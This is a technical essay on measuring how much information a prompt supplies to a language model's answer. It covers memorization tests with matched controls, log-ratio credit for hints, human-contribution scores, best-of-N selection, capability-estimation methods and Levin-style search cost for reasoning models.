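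The minimum has the same weakness as the shortest prompt, because it depends on how hard people have looked. The lowest bit count for a harmful conversation was 43.7 with a model without safety training and 73.5 with one that generated several replies and filtered out harmful ones. But the data contained 1,401 clearly harmful conversations with the first model and only 22 with the second. A larger sample is more likely to include a conversation with a low count, so part of the 30-bit difference may be due to sample size rather than safety.

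Burden and colleagues use Llama 2 as a stand-in for an ordinary user, and they acknowledge that it may represent people badly. The choice of reference model also affects how credit is divided between the prompt and the tested model. Suppose a hint takes 60 bits to encode under the tested model and 10 bits under a stronger reference model that has already learned the trick. Counting the hint as 10 bits would credit the tested model with 50 bits that it didn't have. This suggests using the tested model as its own reference. The code length of the prompt plus that of the answer given the prompt is then the number of bits needed to encode both under the tested model without help.

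At that rate, the Gretzky prompt would probably come to 200 bits or more, since its tokens are hardly predictable, and the line would fail the test. Yet the line is famous, and Llama 2 has quite possibly memorized it. Measuring the prompt in bits therefore prevents a bad argument for memorization, but it doesn't settle whether the model memorized this line. Running the same search on lines the model can't have seen would help answer that.

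### The same search on unseen text

Cooper and colleagues tried the compression test on a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson about thinking through the worst case and then acting. Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained. The search found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05, so the remark also passes the test.

The first of two reservations about this example is that Cooper and colleagues had to relax the rule for success. The code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released checks whether the correct token ranks first at each position, given the correct text before it. In theory this is equivalent to generating the text, but tiny numerical differences can change a token. In 11 of 16 runs, the model failed to generate the target from a prompt that the code had marked as successful. Cooper and colleagues don't say that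 the published results contain this error. For their own test, they required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. Over 23 tokens, this guarantees only a 9% chance of generating the whole remark, so the prompt might not pass under the original definition.

The other reservation is that the prompt is partly a parrot prompt, since it contains many of the remark's own words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", in scrambled order. The search does not prevent this, and the prompt that Schwarzschild and colleagues display for "To be or not to be" also contains that line's opening words. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every target token it reuses. If each reused token counted as one extra token, two would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/24. The Gretzky prompt shares no content words with its target and would keep its ratio of 1.21.

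One remark with a ratio barely above 1 is weak evidence about how often the test goes wrong, but it does show that the search can find a short prompt for unseen text, at least under the relaxed rule. Cooper and colleagues conclude that success on a training text means little until one has run the same procedure on comparable texts from outside the training data. They call this a matched comparison.

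Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, with the parrot prompt, which asks a model to repeat a passage word for word. They used the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 3,000 entries from after its cutoff. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the others, a difference well within sampling error. Someone who had tested only the training passages might have taken 70% for a high rate of memorization, even though the prompt supplied the text.

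The first paper on extracting training data from language models, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2021, ruled out parrot prompts by allowing only short prefixes. But it noted that small refinements to its definition of extraction wouldn't solve the problem, since a prompt can also ask the model to put a given sentence into lower case. A prompt can disguise an answer in so many ways that no list of forbidden prompts will cover them all. A tester who uses a matched comparison doesn't need such a list, because whatever makes training text easy to copy makes the controls equally easy to copy.

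### How much better than the controls

To decide when a score is high enough, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on ranks. The tester first fixes the model, the rule for choosing prompts and the score, which might be the probability of the text after its natural opening. The next step is to compute the score for N controls W₁, …, W_N and for the candidate text s. The p-value is

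p(s) = (1 + number of controls with score(Wᵢ) ≥ score(s)) / (N + 1).

If the candidate were an unseen text drawn in the same way as the N controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top K would be K/(N + 1). If only four of 5,000 controls equal or beat the candidate, its p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A tester who claims memorization at this level will wrongly flag about one in a thousand unseen texts.

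With one control, the lowest p-value the formula can give is 1/2. Gretzky's 1.21 is higher than Brunson's 1.05, so the comparison gives that minimum. It therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, as Cooper and colleagues also say.

ChatGPT's paraphrases of the famous quotations can serve as rough controls. Since 11 of the 100 paraphrases had a ratio above 1, a quotation with a ratio just above 1 would have a p-value of 12/101, or about 12%, which is weak evidence. The paraphrases are imperfect controls because they may differ from the originals in style and length. The random strings and news sentences that Schwarzschild and colleagues relied on as controls resemble famous quotations even less.

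Cooper and colleagues ran the test properly on Wikipedia, with the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They compared 5,000 candidate passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023 with 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and generated the continuation by greedy decoding. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive level from the controls was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at this length would therefore be expected from unseen text. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

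A long exact match is much better evidence of memorization than a short one, though it is rarer. To keep false positives at 0.1%, a 10-token ending must have a probability above 0.95, or a code length of less than a tenth of a bit, to count as memorized. A 50-token ending needs a probability of only about 9 in a million, or 17 bits, so no single cutoff in bits would suit both lengths. After subtracting the false-positive level, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 1.06% of the 10-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings show memorization.

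These figures depend heavily on the quality of the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of those had some of the highest scores. This contamination made the test too cautious. Removing the twelve raised the estimated memorization rate for 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive level. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons other than memorization, such as subject or style, the test flags too many candidates. Sometimes no closely matched controls exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to use other mysteries and say so.

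The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen texts at the 0.1% level should expect about five false alarms. It also holds only on average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a nominal level of 0.1%, the actual false-alarm rate for a particular set would usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. A low score is not evidence that the model has not memorized a text, because another prompt might make the model produce it.

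A text may be clearly more probable than the controls and still be impractical to extract. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data, with a newer novel by the same author. Their threshold was the highest probability of any 50-token stretch of the newer book's own prose, rounded up to 10⁻²¹. Stretches above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a stretch with a probability of 10⁻²¹, and only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts. So for most of the book, the model contains detectable information about the exact wording, but a user who prompts it this way will not get that wording.

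### A control for capabilities

Cooper and colleagues apply matched comparisons only to memorized text, so extending them to capabilities is an inference from their reasoning. The controls for memorization are texts the model can't have stored. If we instead want to know whether the model can solve a problem, the natural controls are wrong answers to the same problem that are similar to the right one in length and form. If the prompt search finds equally short prompts for the wrong answers, a short prompt for the right answer shows only that the search can steer the model.

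The right answer to the GSM8K problem about the birds at the lake is 1300. A search could surely find a few tokens that make a capable model print 1300, but it could probably do the same for 1200 or 1700. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so the 999 wrong ones can serve as controls. If the right answer were easier to reach than all of them, the p-value would be 1/1,000. However, a model may favor some numbers whatever the question, and the right answer might be one of them. The right answers to other AIME problems would be fairer controls, since they have the same general distribution and are almost always wrong for this problem.

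The optimizer works toward a known target, so it can put parts of the answer into the prompt, as it did with Brunson's words. A search for right answers alone is therefore useless as a test of the model's ability. Comparing right answers with wrong ones accounts for this, because the optimizer can put parts of a wrong answer into the prompt just as well. Researchers who train small classifiers on a model's internal states use a related check, control tasks with arbitrary labels.

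Proofs are harder to handle. A tester could make a valid proof invalid by changing one step. The two versions would share nearly all their tokens, and their shortest prompts might well have the same length. Prompt length comes in whole tokens, and the conformal test counts ties against the candidate, so the test would rarely detect a difference. It would probably be better to give the model the proof up to the altered step and compare the code lengths of the valid and invalid continuations.

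Comparing the right answer with wrong ones doesn't rule out recall, because a model that has memorized a textbook solution will also favor the right answer. A tester therefore also needs new problems, written after the training cutoff. As with memorization, a negative result would not show that the ability is missing. Even if the right answer is no easier to reach than the wrong ones, the model may still be able to solve the problem when it works through the steps.

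One of the experiments on forgetting already includes such a control, since it compares true and false answers about Harry Potter. Their code lengths differed clearly both before the retraining (p ≈ 10⁻²³) and after it (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴). If the false answers were as natural as the true ones, fluency alone wouldn't favor the true answers so consistently, so this is fairly good evidence that some knowledge survived.

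Cooper and colleagues point out that the compression results for the same model and for Phi-1.5 lack a comparison of this kind. If the search finds equally short prompts for false statements about the fictional authors, the short prompts show only that Phi-1.5 easily writes sentences of this form. If the original answers need shorter prompts than the false statements do, the model has probably kept some of what it was supposed to forget.

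## How much the prompt raises the answer's probability

The shortest prompt that produces an answer may be one that nobody would write. Someone who wants to divide credit usually has a particular prompt in hand, such as a hint that a user typed, and wants to know how much it helped. A simple way to find out is to compute the code length of the target answer twice, once in the baseline context and once with the prompt added, and subtract. The difference is

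value of p for z = log₂ [P(z|p) / P(z)],

where P(z) is the probability of the answer z in the baseline context and P(z|p) is its probability once the model also has the prompt p. If an answer takes 120 bits without the prompt and 20 bits with it, the prompt supplied 100 bits, and the answer became 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. As a share of the original 120 bits, that is 0.83.

The difference in bits is the sum of the differences for each token. The three-token answer with token probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 takes 6 bits. If a hint raises these to 1, 1/2 and 1/2, it saves 1, 1 and 2 bits, so it helps most with the last token.

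The logarithm gives much more weight to improvements on unlikely answers. A hint that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% saves one bit, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% saves 0.03 bits. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) measures a hint by the difference in a model's performance with and without it, which would treat these two hints as equally good. Under the log-ratio, no hint can save more bits than the answer took without it, so a hint that raises an answer from 50% to 99% saves just under one bit. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), on how far models follow hints, uses log-odds, which compare an answer's probability with that of all the alternatives together. On that scale the same hint scores 6.6 bits. Log-odds may be better for showing how strongly a hint sways a choice among a few options, but only the log-ratio measures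 the saving in code length.

### A score for human contribution

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned the share into a score. They had in mind universities and copyright offices, which have to judge texts that people wrote with the help of a model. For a human input x and an output y, the score is

φ = I(x;y) / I(y),

where I(y) is the code length of the output with no context at all, and I(x;y) is the number of bits that the input saves. In the example above, φ is 0.83.

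Testing the score required texts with different and fairly uncontroversial amounts of human input. The test started with 2,000 each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Models then polished the full text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or a subject of a few words, though the subject was not used for poems. For news, the full articles averaged 533 words, the summaries 78, the titles 9 and the subjects 4. With both scoring models, the scores fell in that order for every kind of text.

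They also asked three annotators which of two texts had more human input. Across 1,500 pairs, the majority agreed with the score 95.93% of the time. However, the scores in each pair differed by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the ratio of information in the input to information in the output. The result therefore shows that people can estimate the score by eye, but it is weaker evidence that the score matches what people ordinarily mean by contribution.

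Several prompt changes that should not matter had little effect on the scores. These were requests for a formal, informal, storytelling or news-reporting style, and two attempts to cheat by telling the model to choose words it rarely used or to mimic human writing. When Xie and colleagues scored texts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models with an open model instead of the one that wrote them, the order of the levels stayed the same. This is useful because companies often do not release their models' output probabilities.

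Other changes moved the scores as the formula implies. Longer articles written from the same title scored lower because the title's bits made up a smaller part of the total. Higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices more random, also lowered the scores. A user's share of the credit for typing the same title can therefore change with a length limit or a software setting.

In real conversations with ChatGPT, requests for editing generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. Two examples from Xie and colleagues scored 92.86% and 16.14%. High scores for editing need careful interpretation because a request to polish a text puts most of the answer in the prompt, much as a parrot prompt does. Such a score is fair if the user wrote the text, but the formula doesn't account for who wrote it, so a passage copied from a book or from another model would score the same.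 A user could even generate an essay from its title and later claim to have supplied a full draft. Xie and colleagues therefore say that authors who use the score to prove originality should have documentation of their original input.

They also tried to estimate the input's minimum contribution from the output alone. They assume the input made the output likely enough to keep its average code length per token below some limit, which they set at 0.55 for Llama-3, in the units of their logarithm. Suppose a 100-token text has a total code length of 220 in those units. Given the input, its code length would be at most 55, so the input must have supplied at least 165, or 75%. If the total is only 44, the formula gives −25%, which they interpret to mean that little or no human input was necessary.

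This minimum is not guaranteed, because the limit is one standard deviation above the average for real outputs. Some real outputs exceed it, perhaps one in six if the values follow a bell curve. Still, the estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the pairs.

### Sampling randomness as the program

Xie and colleagues start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Pass starts from Kolmogorov's difference K(z) − K(z|p), treating the language model as the computer and the randomness that drives its sampling as the program. This gives the same log-ratio, but without the division by I(y).

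We can treat the sampler as drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for the whole output. Arithmetic coding gives each possible output its own interval, with a width equal to the output's probability, and the model writes the output whose interval contains the number. A program consists of the first few binary digits of that number. It forces the output z if every number that begins with those digits falls inside z's interval. The length of the shortest program that forces z, K_M(z|p), replaces K(z|p).

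For example, if z has probability 1/4 and occupies the interval from 1/8 to 3/8, its code length is 2 bits. But two binary digits aren't enough to force z, because numbers that begin with 00 run from 0 to 1/4 and numbers that begin with 01 run from 1/4 to 1/2, and both ranges extend outside the interval. The digits 001 cover the range from 1/8 to 1/4, which lies entirely inside the interval, so the shortest program has 3 digits.

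Pass proves that this gap is always small:

0 ≤ K_M(z|p) − (−log₂ P(z|p)) < 2.

The program can't be shorter than the code length, because m binary digits specify a range of width 2⁻ᵐ, and that range has to fit inside an interval of width P(z|p). The program is less than 2 digits longer than the code length, because every interval contains such a range more than a quarter as wide as the interval, and a range exactly a quarter as wide would take two extra digits.

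The same bounds hold without the prompt. Each program length exceeds its code length by 0 to 2 bits, so the difference between the two program lengths is within 2 bits of the log-ratio. "The prompt supplied 100 bits" is therefore fairly literal, since forcing the answer takes about 100 fewer binary digits when the model has the prompt. If a hint supplies only a bit or so, the log-ratio may show that it helped while the difference in program lengths does not, or the reverse.

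This measure takes the prompt as given, so unlike Cosma's prompting complexity, it requires no search over prompts. It uses the probability of each of the answer's n tokens and of the end-of-output marker, both with and without the prompt. That makes 2(n + 1) probabilities, or 602 for a 300-token answer. If each of those 602 logarithms is off by up to 0.01 bits, the total is off by at most about 6 bits.

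The computation assumes a model that answers directly. If the model reasons first, the probability of the answer depends on the particular reasoning it produced, and Pass adds a penalty for thinking time.

### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline in Xie and colleagues' score is the probability that the model produces the output with no prompt, not even a request for a poem or a patent abstract. The user therefore gets credit for every bit that the request supplies. This may be reasonable for a poem, where choosing the subject is part of the work, but it is unreasonable for a mathematics problem, because a person who copies the problem from a textbook would get credit for much of the solution.

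Suppose a written solution takes 120 bits with no context, 70 after the problem, and 20 after the problem and a hint. Compared with no context, the problem and hint together supply 100 bits, but 50 of these come from the problem, because any solution is very unlikely without it. Measuring how much the hint helped requires including the problem in both runs. The hint then supplies 50 bits, or 71% of the 70 that remain after the problem.

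Pass treats everything that the two runs share as part of the model. In an experiment on GSM8K, both runs contain the problem and the same instruction about how to write the final answer, but only the prompted run contains a hint, which is the first step of a reference solution. If only the prompted run contained the formatting instruction, the measured effect of the hint would include the effect of that instruction.

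*OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training AI agents from conversation, also computes log-ratios in which both probabilities are conditioned on the question. But it names a smaller model as the base generator and a larger one as the scorer that receives the hint. If the two probabilities come from different models, their ratio mixes the effect of the hint with the difference between the models, so measuring the hint's effect alone requires using the same model and changing only the hint.

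Even with the question in both runs, somebody has to decide where the question ends. Suppose the hint in the example above has two sentences. The first says to use induction, and the second gives the key step. After the problem and the first sentence, the solution takes 45 bits. An examiner could just as well have printed "Prove by induction" in the problem itself. The first sentence would then belong to the baseline, and the accounts would be:

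| Where "use induction" belongs | Baseline | With everything | Credit to the hint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hint | 70 bits | 20 bits | 50 bits | 0.71 |
| The question | 45 bits | 20 bits | 25 bits | 0.56 |

The model receives the same text in both cases and writes the same solution with the same probability, but moving one sentence into the baseline halves the measured help. The formula can't determine which baseline is right, because that depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the claim is that a model can prove theorems from their statements alone, the baseline should contain the statement and nothing about the method. The method can go in the baseline if anyone who uses the model would know it.

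Dividing credit within a hint raises a similar problem, because the division depends on which part is counted first. Suppose two sentences express nearly the same idea, and either one alone cuts the solution from 70 bits to 30, while both together cut it to 28. Whichever is counted first gets 40 bits and the other gets 2, for a total of 42 in either order. Pass suggests valuing each message in a conversation given everything before it, so that credit follows the order in which people wrote. Someone who writes down an idea just after a colleague does then gets almost no credit for it, whether they repeated it or had it independently.

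The log-ratio depends on where the hint appears as well as what it says. In a preliminary comparison, Pass found that a correct first step had much less effect in the user's message than at the start of the model's own reasoning. This may be because the model checks or rederives a user's statement but simply continues from its own work.

### Negative values

A prompt can also make an answer less likely. If a misleading hint lowers the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/32, the hint's value is −3 bits. Kolmogorov's version can't fall far below zero, because a program can always ignore p with a small, fixed number of extra bits. A language model has no guaranteed way to ignore its context.

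Correct hints can also have negative values. In the GSM8K experiment, Pass examined six problems on which the first step of the reference solution helped when the model had time to think. When the model had to answer immediately, the same step lowered the probability of the right answer on five of the six. In the problem about the birds at the lake, for example, a first step that ends in 600 might make the model more likely to answer 600 and less likely to answer 1300.

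Large negative values are rare when people score only texts that the prompted model wrote. If the model writes a text by ordinary sampling with the prompt, and the same model supplies both probabilities, the chance that the text has a value of −b bits or lower is at most 2⁻ᵇ. For −10 bits, that is less than one in a thousand. The bound holds because the ratio P(z)/P(z|p), averaged over the texts that the prompted model writes, is at most 1.

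When the model writes the text after reading the prompt, the average value is never negative. A request for a story about a lighthouse supplies many bits of the resulting story, since the model would rarely have written about that lighthouse otherwise. A useless hint for a proof can likewise have a positive value because it caused odd wording. To find out whether a hint helps with a problem, one has to fix the right answer in advance, as Pass does, and the value may then be negative.

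### The bits that remain

In the first example, the answer still takes 20 bits after the prompt. These bits measure how unlikely the model is to write this exact text, even with the prompt. They don't measure the model's contribution, so they don't show that the prompt supplied 83% of the answer and the model 17%.

Suppose that, given the prompt, a model always writes a correct proof but chooses its wording at random from a million equally good versions. Each version has a probability of one in a million, so it takes about 20 bits to encode. A weaker model might produce only one of these versions, and only once in a million attempts, so that version also takes about 20 bits. The code length remaining after the prompt is therefore the same for both models, even though the first always succeeds and the second almost always fails.

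The measure also depends on the sampling temperature. Xie and colleagues point out that at unlimited temperature, an output would have nothing to do with the input, and the measured human contribution would fall to zero. Yet the model would not have become the sole author in any interesting sense. At the other extreme, greedy decoding gives every output a probability of 0 or 1, so the measure is infinite for an answer that appears only with the prompt and zero for one that appears either way.

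The model's training mainly affects the starting figure, the number of bits the answer takes without the prompt. If the answer has 50 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, treating every token as equally likely would take about 830 bits. The model takes only 120 without the prompt, because it has learned grammar, the usual form of a proof and perhaps some of the mathematics. The score leaves out these 710 saved bits. A better model might start at 60 bits instead of 120, and the same prompt could then save at most 60. A lower score for the same prompt may therefore mean that the model could already predict the answer better without it.

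### Help by selection

People also help a model without writing anything when they ask for several outputs and keep the best. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that human selection and editing can be a significant creative contribution, but their score covers only the input.

Picking one of N independent samples supplies at most log₂ N bits. A given text z can be picked only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N × P(z), so selection multiplies the probability of any text by at most N. Picking one of 16 samples supplies at most 4 bits, and picking one of a million supplies at most 20. Selection could therefore make up the 20 bits left in the first example, but someone would have to read a million samples.

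On average the help is smaller. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied a selector who ranks all possible outputs in a fixed order and keeps the highest. Many earlier papers had used an exact formula for the average log-ratio, which in bits is

log₂ N − (N − 1) / (N ln 2).

For 16 samples, the formula gives 2.65 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability 1/2, then choosing the preferred one never supplies more than one bit, however many samples are drawn. Most of the samples are repeats, which give the selector no further choice. The formula is close to the true value when each output is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat.

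Small choices add up over a long task. A person who picks one of 16 continuations at each of 30 steps can supply up to 120 bits, as many as the whole answer took in the first example. That person may have supplied most of the answer without writing any of it.

In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues used an account of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* to estimate how often a model would complete tasks it almost never completed. One method divided a task into milestones and started the model at each one as if it had finished the earlier ones. The estimate is the product of the success rates at the milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recounts that two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in one task, and that the reported upper limit on their success rate was below one in 2,700.

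In the other method, the model wrote N continuations at each step, the researchers sorted them from most to least probable, and an expert took the first one that seemed to make progress. Taking the i-th continuation counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first, 2.6 for the second and 8.1 for the sixteenth. If the help over a whole task adds up to b bits, the model's estimated chance of success without help is 2⁻ᵇ.

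*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could complete often enough to measure directly. The milestone estimates were fairly accurate when a run had to pass every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten true success rates fell outside the estimated range, because models often reached the answer another way.

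The expert method did much worse. In the easiest task, the model had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The task has eight milestones, and counting 1 bit for each gives 2⁻⁸, which is also 0.4%. In the hardest task, the model succeeded in 3% of runs and the estimate was 0.8%, twice the estimate for the easiest task.

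Accepting even the model's first suggestion adds at least 1 bit to the expert's count. Højmark and colleagues observe that one could add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until its bit count equaled that of a hard one. No formula could then convert the bits back into a success rate. The count can also be too high for suggestions further down the list. With 16 continuations, choosing even the fourth adds 4.3 bits, more than the 4 bits that a choice among 16 can supply.

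They compare the method with importance sampling, which estimates the probability of rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. The proper correction is the probability of a continuation without the expert divided by its probability with the expert, which is the inverse of the ratio inside the log-ratio. If 15 of 16 continuations would make progress, an expert who insists on progress raises the probability of each good one by a factor of only about 16/15, which should count as about 0.09 bits. If only one in 16 would, the expert's contribution should count as about 4 bits. The number of bits depends on how often the model would have made a good choice anyway, which can't be determined from the position of the chosen continuation in a list.

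## Counting the model's thinking time

The log-ratio compares an answer's probability with and without a prompt, but it doesn't account for how long the model works before answering. Reasoning models generate thinking tokens before the final answer. Suppose such a model solves a problem in half of its attempts with or without a hint, but each attempt takes an hour without the hint and a minute with it. The log-ratio is zero because the probability is 1/2 in both cases, even though the hint saves 59 minutes of computing per attempt.

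Time matters most when a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof, a password or code that has to pass a set of tests. Anyone with a checker can find such an answer without understanding the problem, by trying every candidate until one passes, but the search may take longer than anyone can wait.

### Why description length misses the search

Kolmogorov complexity ignores search time too, so it gives almost no credit to a hint for a proof that a short search program would eventually find. Let s be the statement of a theorem, z the first valid proof that such a program reaches in a list of all texts ordered by length, and c the program's length in bits. Then K(z|s) ≤ c, and for any hint p

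K(z|s) − K(z|s, p) ≤ c, up to a small constant.

The number c is the same for every theorem, and in a programming language with built-in proof search it would be close to zero. Even a parrot prompt that contains a million-bit proof in full saves only about c bits, because the statement already determines the proof.

This holds for the first valid proof in the list. To print the thousandth, the program also needs the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits. A proof in flowing prose may come after an enormous number of other valid proofs, so its complexity can be large even when the statement is given. But those extra bits only specify which correct proof to print, not how to prove the theorem.

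Suppose a lock's combination has 40 binary digits and a program can test a million combinations per second. Trying all 2⁴⁰ takes about 13 days. If a hint gives 20 of the digits, trying every possibility for the rest takes about one second. A short search program finds the combination either way, so the hint barely shortens the program, but it divides the search time by about a million.

Achille and Soatto make the same point about training data in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025; published in *Entropy* in 2026). A solver that has never studied mathematics could prove any provable theorem by trying every proof. They say training data would therefore provide no information for such a task by either Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure.

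Thinking often lets models solve problems that they can't solve immediately. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, Levin (2026) proved that processing a text can't increase its information about another text by more than a constant. Random processing doesn't help on average either. A model computes its thinking tokens from the question, its weights and some random choices, so by this theorem they add essentially no information about the answer. To explain why thinking helps, a measure has to take computation into account.

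### Program length plus running time

Leonid Levin had proposed such a measure in 1973. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length:

Kt(z|p) = the minimum of [length of π + log₂ (running time of π)],

where π ranges over the programs that print z when they get p as input. For the lock, a program can contain all 40 digits and print them at once. It can also contain none of them and test 2⁴⁰ combinations, which costs log₂ 2⁴⁰ = 40 bits in time, or contain 15 digits and search for the other 25. Apart from a small overhead, each of these programs costs 40 bits. With the hint, the cost falls to 20 bits, so the hint is worth 20 bits, the logarithm of the speed-up.

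*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) also describes an older alternative, which fixes a time limit in advance and takes the shortest program that meets it. The value of a hint then depends on the limit. If the limit allows 2³⁰ tests, a program for the lock must contain 10 of the digits, and the hint shortens it by those 10 bits. If the limit allows 2⁴⁰ tests, the same hint doesn't shorten the program at all. Levin's version needs no limit because it counts each program's running time along with its length.

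Taking the logarithm of running time puts it on the same scale as program length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs that a blind search has to consider, so it lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time would. Levin used this to design a search that runs all programs at once and gives shorter ones more time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains how to run it on an ordinary computer. In a round with budget t, each program of length l runs for at most t × 2⁻ˡ steps, and the budget doubles after every round. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets enough time when the budget reaches 2²⁰, about a million. The exponent, 20, is about equal to the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time.

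Levin showed that searching in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. But that factor can be as large as 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe the best algorithm. Even a modest program has thousands of bits, so this search is not a practical way to prove theorems.

### When information is speed

Ray Solomonoff observed in the 1980s that experience can reduce this factor. Someone who has solved many problems can describe a new method in terms of familiar parts, so its description is shorter and a search finds it sooner. Achille and Soatto apply this idea to language models, which learn from training data which steps are likely to be useful.

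Let h be a line of thought that ends in a correct answer, T(h) its length in steps, and ν(h) the probability that the model generates it. Achille and Soatto define the proper time of a task as the smallest value of T(h)/ν(h) among the lines of thought that solve it. Dividing by the probability corrects for luck. For example, a program for the 40-digit lock could guess 10 digits at random and search for the other 30. A successful run would take only 2³⁰ steps, but just one run in 2¹⁰ would succeed, so the proper time is still 2⁴⁰, the same as for a program that guesses nothing.

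Now compare the same line of thought with and without a prompt p. Its length cancels, which leaves

log₂ (speed-up) = log₂ [ν(h|p) / ν(h)].

The right side is the earlier log-ratio, applied to a line of thought instead of a final answer. Achille and Soatto call it algorithmic mutual information relative to the model, and they prove that it equals the logarithm of the speed-up. The theorem holds for training data as well as prompts. Ten useful bits make the search about 1,024 times as fast, which would cut 17 hours to one minute. A prompt that sets out the whole line of thought gives the largest possible speed-up, leaving the model only the T(h) steps to carry out.

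They acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts proper time as the right measure of effort. A separate, more substantive result supports this choice. A deterministic search that can compute the model's probabilities and always extends the most promising partial line of thought finds a solution within about twice the proper time.

But the formula keeps h fixed, and a hint may help by making a shorter route possible. Suppose the best route without a hint has 1,000 steps and a probability of 1/64, so its proper time is 64,000. With the hint, the best route has 125 steps and a probability of 1/8, so its proper time is 1,000. The search is 64 times as fast, which is a saving of 6 bits, 3 from the higher probability and 3 from the shorter route. Comparing the probabilities of a single fixed route with and without the hint would miss the 3 bits from the shorter route.

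Achille and Soatto also state the theorem for the best possible model, using Kolmogorov's K in place of the model's code length. Once the baseline includes the task and its checker, K is nearly zero for the shortest successful line of thought, for the same reason as with proofs, so no prompt could add much information. The ideal model would assign that line of thought a high probability immediately, but only because K does not count the search needed to find it. The theorem is therefore informative only for models whose probabilities someone can compute in a reasonable time.

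Many different lines of thought may lead to a correct answer, so Achille and Soatto also define a search cost that combines them. Let F(t) be the probability that the model finds a verified answer within t steps. If someone stops each attempt after t steps and starts again, it takes 1/F(t) attempts on average to succeed, at a total cost of about t/F(t). The search cost is the lowest value of t/F(t) over all cutoffs t. Here is an invented example:

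| Cutoff t | F(t) without hint | t/F(t) | F(t) with hint | t/F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 20% | 500 |
| 500 | 20% | 2,500 | 40% | 1,250 |
| 8,000 | 50% | 16,000 | 50% | 16,000 |

If these are the only cutoffs available, the search takes 2,500 steps without the hint and 500 with it. The hint makes the search five times as fast, which is worth 2.3 bits. An evaluator who allowed 8,000 steps per attempt and counted correct answers would find no difference. In practice nobody knows the best cutoff in advance, but standard restart schedules take an expected number of steps within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

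If a model had unlimited time, a hint would have no value for a problem whose answers can be checked, because the model could search until it found the answer unaided. Achille and Soatto make a similar point about training. With unlimited computing and a reward only for correct results, a model could choose its chess moves by searching through every continuation, without learning anything about chess. They call such models "savants" and recommend measuring success per unit of computing.

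### Building the prompt value

Pass defines a prompt's value using the model's typical line of thought. He considers comparing two measures of search effort instead, but rejects this because such a measure may depend on extremely rare lines of thought. His definition keeps Levin's sum of description length and the logarithm of running time, with the language model as the computer.

The calculation starts with one sampled line of thought H. The model thinks until it stops of its own accord. The evaluator then goes back and considers cutting H short after each possible number of tokens t, including zero. At each cut, the evaluator adds the marker that ends the thinking and computes the code length of the target answer z. To this they add log₂ κ(t), where κ(t) is the cost of an attempt with t thinking tokens. The best cut is the one with the lowest total:

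Kt(z|y; H) = the minimum over t of [−log₂ P(z | y, first t tokens of H) + log₂ κ(t)],

where y is the context, with or without the prompt.

Suppose an attempt costs one unit per thinking token and 16 units for everything else. One line of thought might give these figures:

| Thinking tokens kept | Probability of answer | Code length | Cost | log₂ of cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/256 | 8 bits | 16 | 4 bits | 12 bits |
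| 112 | 1/16 | 4 bits | 128 | 7 bits | 11 bits |
| 496 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 512 | 9 bits | 10 bits |
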